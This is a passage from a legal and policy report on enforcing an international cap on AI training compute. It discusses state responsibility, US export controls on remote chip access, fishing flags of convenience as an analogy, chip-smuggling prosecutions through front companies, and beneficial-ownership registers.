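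The provider's state can learn who is paying if it requires the provider to find out. But that state may have only a slight connection to the provider. Aolani, for example, operates in Malaysia under a holding company in the Cayman Islands, whose government has no obvious way to see what Aolani's customers compute.

An exporter's home state can use future supplies as leverage. In 2024, American pressure led G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to give up its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. According to The Decoder, this allowed G42 to keep buying Nvidia chips and receive a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. This leverage is weaker against a company that already has all the chips it needs.

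The state where the engineers work can act against them even if the chips are outside its jurisdiction. A government can also regulate its own citizens abroad. Since October 2022, for example, Americans anywhere have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips.

A court would judge each government's conduct separately. Albania was responsible in *Corfu Channel* even though it may not have laid the mines, and Serbia had to use its influence over forces outside its territory. If the treaty required reasonable preventive measures, Norway could not ignore a warning on the ground that China should have restrained ByteDance. But without a warning, each government might have too little of the evidence to recognise a violation.

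### Must a home state control its companies abroad?

International law generally allows a state to regulate what its own companies do in other countries, because they have its nationality. It is much less clear that a state has to do so.

One obstacle is that a foreign subsidiary is legally a separate company. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice treated a company as Canadian because it was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada, even though Belgium said most of the shareholders were Belgian. By that test, Spring is Singaporean rather than Chinese. China could still order ByteDance to use its ownership to control Spring.

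Governments have resisted attempts to regulate subsidiaries directly. In 1982 the United States banned foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, cited the ban when it failed to deliver an order. A court in The Hague ruled that it had to deliver, because Sensor was a Dutch company and the United States had no sufficient basis in international law for the ban.

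Human rights bodies have argued for a wider duty. In 2017 the United Nations Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights said that states must take reasonable steps to prevent abuses abroad by companies they can control, including those registered or based in their territory. The same year, the Human Rights Committee considered a complaint about two companies registered in Canada that were building homes in an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. It accepted that a state may sometimes have to stop its companies from undermining human rights abroad, but rejected the complaint because the link between Canada and the alleged violations was too weak.

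The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are more cautious. According to their commentary, human rights law generally neither requires states to regulate their companies' activities abroad nor prohibits them from doing so.

The best reason for a home-state duty is that the host may be poor or dependent on the investor, while the managers and the money are within the home state's reach. The main objection is that companies could receive conflicting orders from two governments, and powerful states could use the duty to interfere in weaker ones. The human rights statements are also not binding in themselves and do not address limits on computation, so they would only weakly support a complaint about a compute cap.

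A home state's responsibility would therefore depend mainly on the treaty's wording. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to extend its criminal law to its nationals' conduct anywhere, but only for natural persons, not companies. If a compute cap used the same wording, State A would have to make it a crime for its engineers to break the cap abroad, but might not have to do the same for Firm F. The law of the sea also covers private companies that mine the international seabed. Each company needs a sponsoring state, which must supervise it even though the seabed is no state's territory.

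### When is a state responsible for helping another?

Suppose State A's science ministry secretly trains a model above the cap at a data centre in State B, and both states have joined the treaty. State A has broken the cap, and State B may be responsible for helping under Article 16 of the ILC Articles. The International Court of Justice described this article in *Bosnian Genocide* as reflecting customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

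The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 16 discusses states that let others use their territory for an attack. In April 1986 American aircraft took off from British bases to bomb Libya, and Libya held Britain partly responsible. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. If that had been correct, Britain would not have assisted a wrongful act.

To hold a state responsible under Article 16, an accuser has to show that:

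- the state itself gave the help, for example by leasing out a public data centre or approving an export
- the help contributed significantly to another state's wrongful act
- the helper knew the circumstances that made the act wrongful
- the act would also have been wrongful if the helper had done it

Article 16 often does not cover a private training run because the helper must have assisted another state. If Firm F acted alone in State B and State B took every reasonable measure to stop it, neither state has broken a duty of diligence, and Article 16 does not apply. If State B knew about the run and ignored it, it is in breach. But a government that had approved Firm F's chips would have helped the company train the model rather than helped State B ignore the training.

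Knowledge can also be difficult to prove. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the judges were not convinced that Serbia's leaders clearly knew, when they supplied aid, that it would be used for genocide. Likewise, an official who approves a shipment of 10,000 chips for commercial cloud services does not know about an illegal training run that somebody plans a year later. A second approval would be much harder to defend if another government had meanwhile produced good evidence that State A's ministry was misusing the first shipment.

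Under the Commission's commentary, the state must have intended to facilitate the wrongful act as well as known about it. Some lawyers consider this too strict. Harriet Moynihan of the British research institute Chatham House argued in 2016 that a state's wilful blindness to credible evidence should count as knowledge. International courts have not settled the point.

### The American rule on remote access

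On 19 November 2026 an interim rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect, extending US export controls to computing power that companies rent abroad. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. As The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, the control also covers access through an intermediary. ByteDance would therefore not avoid the control by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary.

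BIS expresses the limit as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A customer with 757 H100s would stay below it but could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. The rule limits cluster size rather than the total computation in a training run, so it could not replace a compute cap.

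The rule also makes it harder for sellers to plead ignorance. A seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the control also applies when a data centre changes customers later, even if its operator had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already serving these companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

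Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. Shipments to a company with an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the recipient, destination and number of chips. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, with an exception for preapproved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

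It is uncertain whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. It used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to give the agency power over remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power.

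BIS also says a licence has been required since 2023 wherever a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's claims about past deals as contestable. If BIS is right, some companies may have broken the rules through arrangements that they and their suppliers thought were legal.

The early effects suggest that an exporter's home state has considerable power over computing abroad. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) quotes an unnamed industry insider as saying that Nvidia had temporarily suspended server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Lenders also delayed a loan extension for a Malaysian data-centre company with many Chinese customers. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of misusing export controls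 and promised to protect China's interests, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

BIS is also putting pressure on host governments. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will look for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting organisations. This resembles a duty of due diligence, except that the United States imposed it without the host states' agreement.

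The United States has done less to control its own developers abroad. Its rule concerns customers from embargoed countries, so it does not limit how large a model an American company may train in Abu Dhabi. It also does not cover data centres inside the United States. If the United States joined a compute cap that covered its companies' work abroad, it would need a separate law to implement it.

Congress has concentrated on exports too. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that one of these bills, the AI Overwatch Act, contained provisions the White House had added on Chinese access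 through overseas data centres.

### A host outside the treaty

If State B never joined the compute cap, it could openly invite Firm F to train there without breaking any promise. Article 16 would not make it responsible for helping another state break the cap either, for the same reason that Pakistan could not be responsible for helping Iran and Libya violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

State A would then be the obvious target for complaints, but it could reply that the training took place outside its territory. This would be a good defence if State A had promised only to police data centres at home, but a poor one if it had promised to control its companies everywhere and had let Firm F's managers direct the run from its capital. Firm F could make even this broader promise hard to apply by registering a new company in State B and moving its owners, managers and engineers there.

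The other parties could still refuse to supply State B with chips or rent it computing power, but this would work only while State B depended on them. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre expert, told Yicai Global that Southeast Asian operators might turn to Chinese AI chips, although the chips still needed time to mature.

### Satellites and ships

A company could also put its chips in orbit, where there is no host state in the usual sense. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. In 2025 the American company Starcloud sent an H100 into orbit and trained a very small language model on it. One H100 would need about 80 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so orbital training is not yet a practical way to break a cap.

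A ship would be more practical. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 1.4 megawatts, and the engines of a large cruise ship can generate tens of megawatts. On the high seas, a ship is generally subject only to the state that registered it. The owner would still need to buy chips and fuel, and officials could inspect the ship when it entered port. But while the ship stayed at sea, the owner would have chosen which country had the main power to stop the training.

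## What do flags of convenience in fishing show about moving offshore?

The country that registers a fishing ship, known as its flag state, has the main duty to police it. Fishing companies have chosen their own regulators for decades, since an owner who dislikes one country's rules can often register the ship in another. A flag of convenience is a registration in a state with which the owner has little connection, often for lighter rules. Governments that lost fish to such ships could not take over other countries' registries, so they put pressure on ports, buyers and owners. Some of their methods could also work against a company that moved AI training to a country that did not enforce a compute cap.

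### How an owner picks a flag and hides behind it

Some countries register any foreign ship for a fee. Others require a local owner, but a foreigner can often meet that requirement by setting up a shell company there, according to the Environmental Justice Foundation's *Off the Hook* (2020). Landlocked Mongolia has a ship registry, which is run from Singapore. Oceana's *Whose Flag is it Anyway?* reports that foreign entities were the legal owners of 77% of Panama's large-scale fishing fleet in March 2024.

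Foreign registration is lawful, and an owner may simply want lower taxes. The Environmental Justice Foundation, a British charity, objects mainly to the secrecy that these registries allow. Oceana's *Beyond the Flag* (2025) points out that most countries do not require anyone to disclose who owns a fishing vessel and do not track which foreign-flagged ships their citizens own.

An owner in trouble can also change flags. The old registry issues a certificate removing the ship, and a new registry lists it, sometimes under a new name and shell company. A study led by the research group Global Fishing Watch found 116 flag states involved in such changes, but a fifth of them accounted for about 80% of the activity, according to Mongabay's *Study aims to unmask fishing vessels and owners obscured by loopholes* (2023).

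The *Thunder*, which fished illegally for toothfish near Antarctica, sailed under the flags of Togo, Mongolia and Nigeria, among others. The regional fisheries commission blacklisted it in 2006, but it kept fishing and earned an estimated $60 million over the following years. In April 2015, after campaigners had chased it for 110 days, it sank off São Tomé and Príncipe, apparently because its crew had scuttled it. A local court fined three of its officers about $17 million, and Spain later fined people and companies linked to the ship about €8 million. Even if everyone had paid, the fines would have totalled less than half of those estimated earnings.

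Countries sell registrations because the fees cost them little to collect, while the vessels damage other countries' fish stocks. Matthew Gianni and Walt Simpson estimated in 2005 that the main open registries earned only about $3 million a year from large fishing vessels. A country that attracted data centres could gain far more in investment and electricity sales, so it would have a stronger motive not to ask awkward questions.

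### How much illegal fishing happens under these flags?

Officials usually count illegal fishing together with unreported and unregulated fishing, so the totals include some catches that broke no law. In the best-known estimate, published in 2009, David Agnew and colleagues put the illegal and unreported catch in the early 2000s at 11 million to 26 million tonnes a year, worth $10 billion to $23.5 billion. Later writers often repeat only the top of the range. INTERPOL, in a report on fisheries crime, calls $23.5 billion a conservative estimate. *Flags for Sale*, a 2020 study of why certain registries attract foreign ships, acknowledges that the current extent of the problem is uncertain.

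None of these totals shows how much of the catch came from ships with flags of convenience. Researchers have instead looked at the flags of ships with known violations. *Flags for Sale* cites Miller and Sumaila's finding that flags of convenience were more common among such ships than in the world's fishing fleet. In 2018 Victor Galaz and colleagues reported that 70% of the ships known to have fished illegally were or had been registered in a tax haven, compared with about 4% of all fishing vessels.

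The gap between those two percentages is probably overstated, because the 70% includes any past registration whereas the 4% counts only current ones. Some owners may also have turned to a lax registry after a stricter country expelled them, in which case the violation led to the flag rather than resulting from it.

Many offenders do not need a foreign flag. The Financial Transparency Coalition (2024) found that a third of the vessels accused of illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing flew China's flag. China has one of the world's most capable governments, so weak registries cannot fully explain illegal fishing.

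### The "genuine link"

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state decide which ships may fly its flag. Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but the convention does not define the link. Under Article 94, the flag state must effectively exercise "jurisdiction and control" over the ship and must investigate if another state reports that it has failed to do so.

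The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) considered the genuine link after Guinea seized the *Saiga* in 1997, a tanker that had been refuelling fishing boats off the Guinean coast. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but a Cypriot company owned it, a Scottish company managed it, a Swiss company had chartered it and its crew was Ukrainian. Guinea argued that Saint Vincent could not control a ship without jurisdiction over its owner or operator, and that Guinea could therefore ignore the flag.

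In *M/V "Saiga" (No. 2)* (1999), the judges held that the requirement of a genuine link between a ship and its flag state is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a ship's registration. They also found that Guinea had not proved the link was missing. The International Law Commission had proposed in 1956 that states need recognise a ship's flag only if such a link existed, but governments left that out of the treaty they adopted in 1958.

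The ruling protects ships from governments that might question a flag as an excuse to seize them, but critics say it gives implicit support to flags of convenience. The tribunal's president, Tomas Heidar, defended it in a speech, *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* (2026), saying the judges decided only that a state may not disregard another's flag. They have not yet decided what follows if a flag state cannot or will not control its ships.

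### What a flag state owes

In 2013 a commission of seven West African states asked ITLOS what a flag state must do about ships that fish illegally in other countries' exclusive economic zones. These zones extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, and the coastal state controls fishing in them. ITLOS (2015) replied that the coastal state has the primary responsibility there, but that the flag state has duties too. It must:

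- forbid its ships to fish in the zone without the coastal state's permission
- monitor its ships and enforce the rules
- impose penalties that deter violations and deprive offenders of their profits
- investigate any violation that the coastal state reports, and tell that state what it has done

These are duties of due diligence. A flag state whose ship fished illegally has a complete defence if it took all necessary and appropriate measures. If it did not, it can be liable over a single incident, so the coastal state does not have to show a pattern of violations.

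The opinion is not binding, and it covers only the waters of the states that asked for it. It also leaves some doubt about whether a state must control citizens who own foreign-flagged ships. The judges' reasoning mentions a state's nationals as well as its ships, but their formal answers on this point refer only to ships. A home state could use the same ambiguity if one of its companies trained a model abroad.

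If a compute cap imposed similar duties, a host state would need to register large clusters, inspect them and answer other governments' reports. It would also have to deprive violators of their gains. A fine might not be enough if the model was worth more, so the state would probably have to make the company delete every copy.

The judges also said that only the European Union is liable under the fishing agreements it makes on its members' behalf, because it has exclusive power over such agreements. This holds even though the member states register and police the ships. If the EU joined a compute cap, the treaty would have to specify whether the EU or the member state with the chips was responsible for a violation.

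### One standard for rich and poor

Seabed mining raises a similar problem, because a mining company can look for a lenient state to sponsor it. In 2008 Nauru and Tonga each proposed to sponsor a company. According to the American Society of International Law, Nauru had fewer than 10,000 people and an annual economic output of $34 million. Its government worried that an accident could cost more than it could pay. The question of what sponsoring states owe went to the tribunal's seabed chamber.

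ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) required only diligence, as the fishing opinion later did, but it held poor countries to the same general standard as rich ones. Otherwise, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter rules. The judges warned against the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience".

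Countries with more scientific and technical capability can have a stricter duty to take precautions against uncertain risks. The required diligence also increases with the danger of the activity and may change as knowledge improves.

The seabed chamber's approach is stricter than the International Court of Justice's approach to climate change, which takes more account of a state's resources. Every country emits greenhouse gases, but no country has to sponsor a mining company. A government that cannot supervise 10,000 AI chips can likewise refuse to host them, so the seabed chamber's approach suits a compute cap better. A lower standard for poor countries would also give developers a reason to move there.

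A common standard still applies only to states that have joined the treaty. In April 2025, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with mining projects sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, applied to the United States for permission to mine the international seabed. The United States has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

### Controls that bypass the flag state

A fishing ship eventually has to land its catch and take on fuel. The Agreement on Port State Measures, in force since June 2016, relies on this. A foreign ship must ask permission before it enters port. If the port state has good evidence of illegal fishing, it must keep the ship out or let it in only for inspection, and it must deny the ship fuel and other services. The port state doesn't need the flag state's consent to do this in its own port. One hundred states, including 60% of those with ports, had committed to the agreement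 by the time Angola, Eritrea, Morocco and Nigeria joined, according to Global Seafood Alliance's *100 States endorse FAO Agreement on Port State Measures*. China joined in 2025 after years of preparation, according to Chen and Wang's *China's ratification of the agreement on port state measures* (2025).

The agreement has gaps. Its main rules cover only foreign ships, so they don't apply to a Chinese vessel returning to a Chinese port. A ship can also avoid strict ports for longer by passing its catch to a refrigerated carrier at sea. It is also unclear how well ports apply the agreement. The review in *Results of the 2024 questionnaire* (2025), from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), relies on governments' reports about themselves. The parties also reported difficulties in carrying out the agreement at their April 2025 meeting, according to FAO's *Illegal, Unreported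 and Unregulated (IUU) fishing*.

Regional fisheries bodies also blacklist ships, and their members then refuse to license or serve those ships. Many larger ships have a permanent identification number, which helps officials recognise them after a name change. But the *Thunder* kept operating for nine years while blacklisted because some countries were still willing to register it.

The European Union puts pressure on the flag state itself. Since 2010 it has required most imported sea fish to have a certificate from the flag state confirming that the catch was legal. If a country fails to control its ships, the European Commission can issue a formal warning, called a yellow card. A country that does not improve may get a red card, after which the EU refuses fish from its ships.

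Thailand received a yellow card from the EU in 2015, rewrote its fishing laws and had the card lifted in 2019. Sri Lanka, which sold large amounts of tuna and swordfish to Europe, lost access to the market in 2015 and regained it the next year. Elsewhere the results were weaker. Panama received a yellow card in 2012, had it lifted in 2014 and received another in 2019. Cameroon kept registering ships that fished far from its waters, despite its yellow card, and got a red card in 2023. By 2025 the EU had not given China a card, although many of the accused ships fly its flag. A country with little fish to sell to Europe has less to lose, and a shipowner can respond to a red card by changing flags.

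States can also punish their own citizens for illegal fishing under a foreign flag. In 2016 Spain fined companies and people linked to Vidal Armadores, a Galician fishing business, almost €18 million over ships in the Southern Ocean. But later that year Spain's Supreme Court ended a criminal case against the business's owners, ruling that Spanish courts had no jurisdiction over the alleged offences on the high seas. Spain's power to punish them therefore depended on which of its laws applied outside its borders.

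These controls seem to work best together. In the Southern Ocean, the estimated illegal catch of toothfish fell from more than 30,000 tonnes in the 1996–97 season to less than 4,000 a decade later. During that time, governments introduced catch certificates and blacklists, closed ports, and sent patrols. Nobody can say how much each measure contributed, and the ships had already depleted some stocks. Some ships also moved to the high seas from French and Australian waters, where patrols could arrest them.

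### The same controls on AI training

In an AI version of this system, the data centre corresponds to the ship and its host state to the flag state. Chip exporters resemble ports because they can withhold the chips a data centre needs.

| Control on fishing | Counterpart for AI training | How a company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Ports refuse entry, fuel and repairs | Exporters refuse chips, spare parts and technical support | Stockpile chips or buy from resellers |
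| Fisheries bodies blacklist ships | States share a list of data centres and operators that broke the cap | Move the chips to a new company |
| The EU closes its market to a flag state's fish | Supplier states deny chips and cloud services to the whole host country | Move to another host |
| Home states punish shipowners | Home states punish executives, investors and engineers | Hide who owns or runs the project |

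The American rule on remote access to chips already works somewhat like a port control, and it has a similar gap for data centres in the United States. If the country that controlled the chips itself tolerated illegal training, other states would have much less to withhold.

States could also copy the EU's catch certificates by admitting a model to their markets only if the host state certified how much computation its training used. This would put pressure on a company that sold its model, but it would not affect one that used the model privately for research or gave it to an army.

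### Where the comparison breaks down

AI is in some ways easier to control than fishing. A ship can move between oceans, but a large data centre stays where its power supply is. The host state can send inspectors by road, whereas a flag state may have a ship on the other side of the world, so the host state would be less able to claim that it could not reach the violator. However, a company can change its place of registration as easily as a ship changes flags, so a treaty that assigned responsibility only by registration would repeat the weakness of the genuine link requirement.

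AI suppliers are also much more concentrated than ports. If 60% of port states apply strict rules, a shipowner can look for a port in the other 40%. A developer that cannot get advanced chips made by TSMC has few good alternatives, at least until Chinese chips improve.

But a ship needs ports throughout its working life, whereas a data centre can run for years on chips it already has. Exporters would have the most influence before they delivered the chips, when there might not yet be a violation to punish.

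Confiscating an illegal catch stops the owner from selling it, but seizing a data centre does not stop a company from selling or using a model that someone has already copied elsewhere. A company could train a model in a country with lax rules, send it abroad and abandon the site, much as the *Thunder*'s crew abandoned their ship, except that the company would still have its product.

Fishing controls also work better because owners tend to make repeated illegal trips. Suppose inspectors detect one illegal trip in ten. An owner who makes ten such trips has about a 65% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9^10). At the same detection rate, a company that needs only one illegal training run has a 10% chance of being caught. A fish stock can usually recover from one illegal catch, whereas a single dangerous model might cause lasting harm. Under the seabed chamber's reasoning, that greater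 risk would require more diligence from a state that hosts AI chips than from a trawler's flag state.

Enforcement would also have to be faster. The European Commission normally gives a country at least six months to respond to a yellow card, but an illegal training run could be over within a month. Exporters might therefore have to suspend supplies after the first credible report, before the host state had finished investigating, which would sometimes punish a country that had done nothing wrong.

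## How do shell companies hide who is buying AI chips?

Exporters can refuse chips to a company that has broken a compute cap only if they know that the company is the real buyer. A developer can hide behind a front company, much as a shipowner does. American prosecutors have described how this works in a series of cases since 2025, accusing the defendants of breaking American export controls by sending Nvidia chips to China. The cases don't show any state breaking a promise, because no treaty forbade the sales, but a company preparing a covert training run could obtain chips in much the same way.

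### From the first sale to the final user

In the route prosecutors describe, a manufacturer or distributor first makes an apparently lawful sale to a buyer of record, the customer named on the invoice. This buyer tells the seller where the chips will be used. The chips go to an intermediary country, often Malaysia or Singapore, and someone then sends them on to a different final user in China.

The papers for the first shipment can look valid. In a Los Angeles case, servers left the United States for Malaysia or Singapore, and exporting them there did not require a licence at the time, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the servers then continued to China.

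Bank records can reveal more than shipping papers, because the final user has to pay somebody. Prosecutors traced $3.89 million in transfers from China in a Florida case and more than $50 million in a Texas one.

### Front companies in Florida and Texas

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, never took part in a property deal despite its name, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors charged its two owners and two other people in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the group allegedly found customers in China before placing orders through Janford and a second American company. One defendant's electronics business in Alabama supplied the chips.

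The indictment describes four exports. Through two of them, 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten supercomputers containing H100s, as well as 50 separate H200s, a newer version of the H100.

One of the owners allegedly boasted that his father did the same work for the Chinese Communist Party, according to SFist (2025). If he did, investigators would have a reason to look for official involvement, but the boast would not show that any official had ordered Janford's purchases.

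The Texas case was much larger. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about seven months. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes the local US attorney as saying that Hao Global "had virtually no assets or resources".

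The same investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper, led to charges against two more men in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that one had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of a company that did not exist. The other, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Chinese technology company, allegedly discussed what false story to tell officials after they had detained a shipment.

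### Thousands of dummy servers

A small front company may have no premises worth inspecting. But in the case involving Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, the buyer of record had rented warehouses, and inspectors visited them. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker who worked for the company as a contractor.

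According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, three men directed a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and false documents presented that company as the final user. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of the servers went to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025. They do not say how much of the rest did, so the $2.5 billion is not an estimate of how much was smuggled.

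Super Micro's compliance staff checked on the servers in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 of them. Prosecutors allege that many were non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker putting serial-number stickers on replicas. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

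An inspector who only counts machines and reads their serial numbers can therefore miss the diversion of a whole warehouse of them. Switching on a random sample and running a calculation on each machine would have exposed the replicas, but this takes longer and needs a power supply.

Super Micro is not a defendant. It told AP that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. If the indictment is accurate, the company's compliance staff were among the people deceived, even though one of the accused sat on its board. Some people in a company can know about a scheme while others there do not, as can happen in a government.

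### Pleas, verdicts and allegations

Sun pleaded guilty in the autumn of 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large.

In October 2026 federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian technology company Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million, as Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reported. Prosecutors say the company sent servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China. Lui has pleaded not guilty. In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

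In November a jury in Brooklyn convicted the Chinese technology company Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets and of deceiving banks about its business in Iran. The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports convictions on 10 of 12 counts. Prosecutors had long accused Huawei of operating in Iran through Skycom, a Hong Kong company that it controlled but described to banks as an independent partner. Although the case did not concern chip smuggling, it shows that even a very large company may hide its control of a small one.

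| Case | Plea or verdict | Allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | None when prosecutors announced the charges in November 2025 | Four people exported chips through a front company |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty | Two other men disguised shipments or planned to mislead officials |
| Super Micro | Sun pleaded guilty | Liaw and Chang directed the scheme |
| Earthmade Computer | Lui pleaded not guilty | Lui helped to smuggle servers to China through Malaysia |
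| Huawei | Guilty on 10 counts, with an appeal planned | The jury rejected charges of racketeering and conspiracy to obstruct justice |

### How many chips get through?

Dennis counts about $974 million in four cases, leaving out Huawei. The total is only a rough guide because it adds together server values, attempted exports and, for Janford, bank transfers.

Researchers think the whole trade is much larger. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's later estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is not directly comparable, because it covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025 and adjusts for the power of each chip. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips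 had reached China in three months.

The four prosecutions cover about a twentieth of the roughly $20 billion that 660,000 H100s would have cost. This is consistent with Epoch AI's assumption that a quarter of the trade had been detected, because journalists and officials detect far more than prosecutors can prove in court.

Even the smaller cases involve enough hardware to exceed a low cap on training compute. Lui's indictment mentions a single purchase of 100 servers with H100s. If each server held the usual eight chips, they could have exceeded 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks. Janford's 400 A100s would have needed almost eight months.

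### Legal owners and beneficial owners

A company's share register lists the legal owner of its shares, which may be another company. The beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company, possibly through several firms in different countries. A beneficial owner can also appoint nominees to hold shares or act as directors on their behalf. Many countries allow this, and investors sometimes do it for ordinary reasons such as privacy.

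The main international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. Since 2022, FATF has told countries in its Recommendation 24 to make companies keep accurate information about their beneficial owners. A public body must also hold this information, unless the country has an equally efficient alternative. Nominees must disclose that they are nominees. The standard is not a treaty, but FATF publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks treat customers in those countries more cautiously.

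Countries usually identify a company's beneficial owners by an ownership threshold, which FATF says should be no higher than 25%. Suppose Ms X owns 50% of a Singaporean holding company that owns 40% of a chip buyer. Her indirect share of the buyer is 0.50 × 0.40 = 20%, below a 25% threshold. She might still control the buyer through a right to choose its directors, so FATF also asks about control by other means. If nobody meets either test, a bank may instead record the senior manager, who could be an employee who knows nothing about where the money came from.

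How useful a register is also depends on who can read it and whether anyone checks it. Britain's has been open to the public since 2016. In 2022, the European Union's highest court ended general public access to member states' registers to protect privacy. Singapore and Hong Kong allow only the authorities to see theirs. In all these places, companies supply the information themselves, so a smuggler may submit false details.

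In the Janford case, even an accurate register would have listed only the front company's two owners, not the customers in China it was buying for. FATF's definition of a beneficial owner also covers a person on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction, so a bank that asked who was behind the transfers from China might have learned more than a registrar.

### The American retreat from ownership reporting

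The United States began collecting this information in January 2024. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to tell the Treasury Department who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. The government expected the rule to cover about 32 million companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. It kept the requirement only for foreign companies registered to do business there, and they did not have to name American owners.

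The Treasury wanted to spare small businesses the paperwork, and nearly all of the 32 million had nothing to do with crime. A smuggler could also have filed a false report, but that was a crime, and even a false name gives investigators someone to question. Without reports, investigators must rely on banks, state records and subpoenas, which takes longer.

If the United States joined a compute cap, it would have less information about who owns American chip buyers than it had planned to collect in 2024.

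### The 50% affiliates rule

American export law restricts sales to companies on the Entity List, a government blacklist. Before September 2025, exporters could generally sell to a listed company's subsidiary if the subsidiary was not itself on the list. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a rule that extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies.

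The calculation adds up the stakes of different listed companies, so two that own 30% and 20% of a firm reach the 50% threshold together, as The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, then C is covered, even though the listed company's indirect share of C is only 25%.

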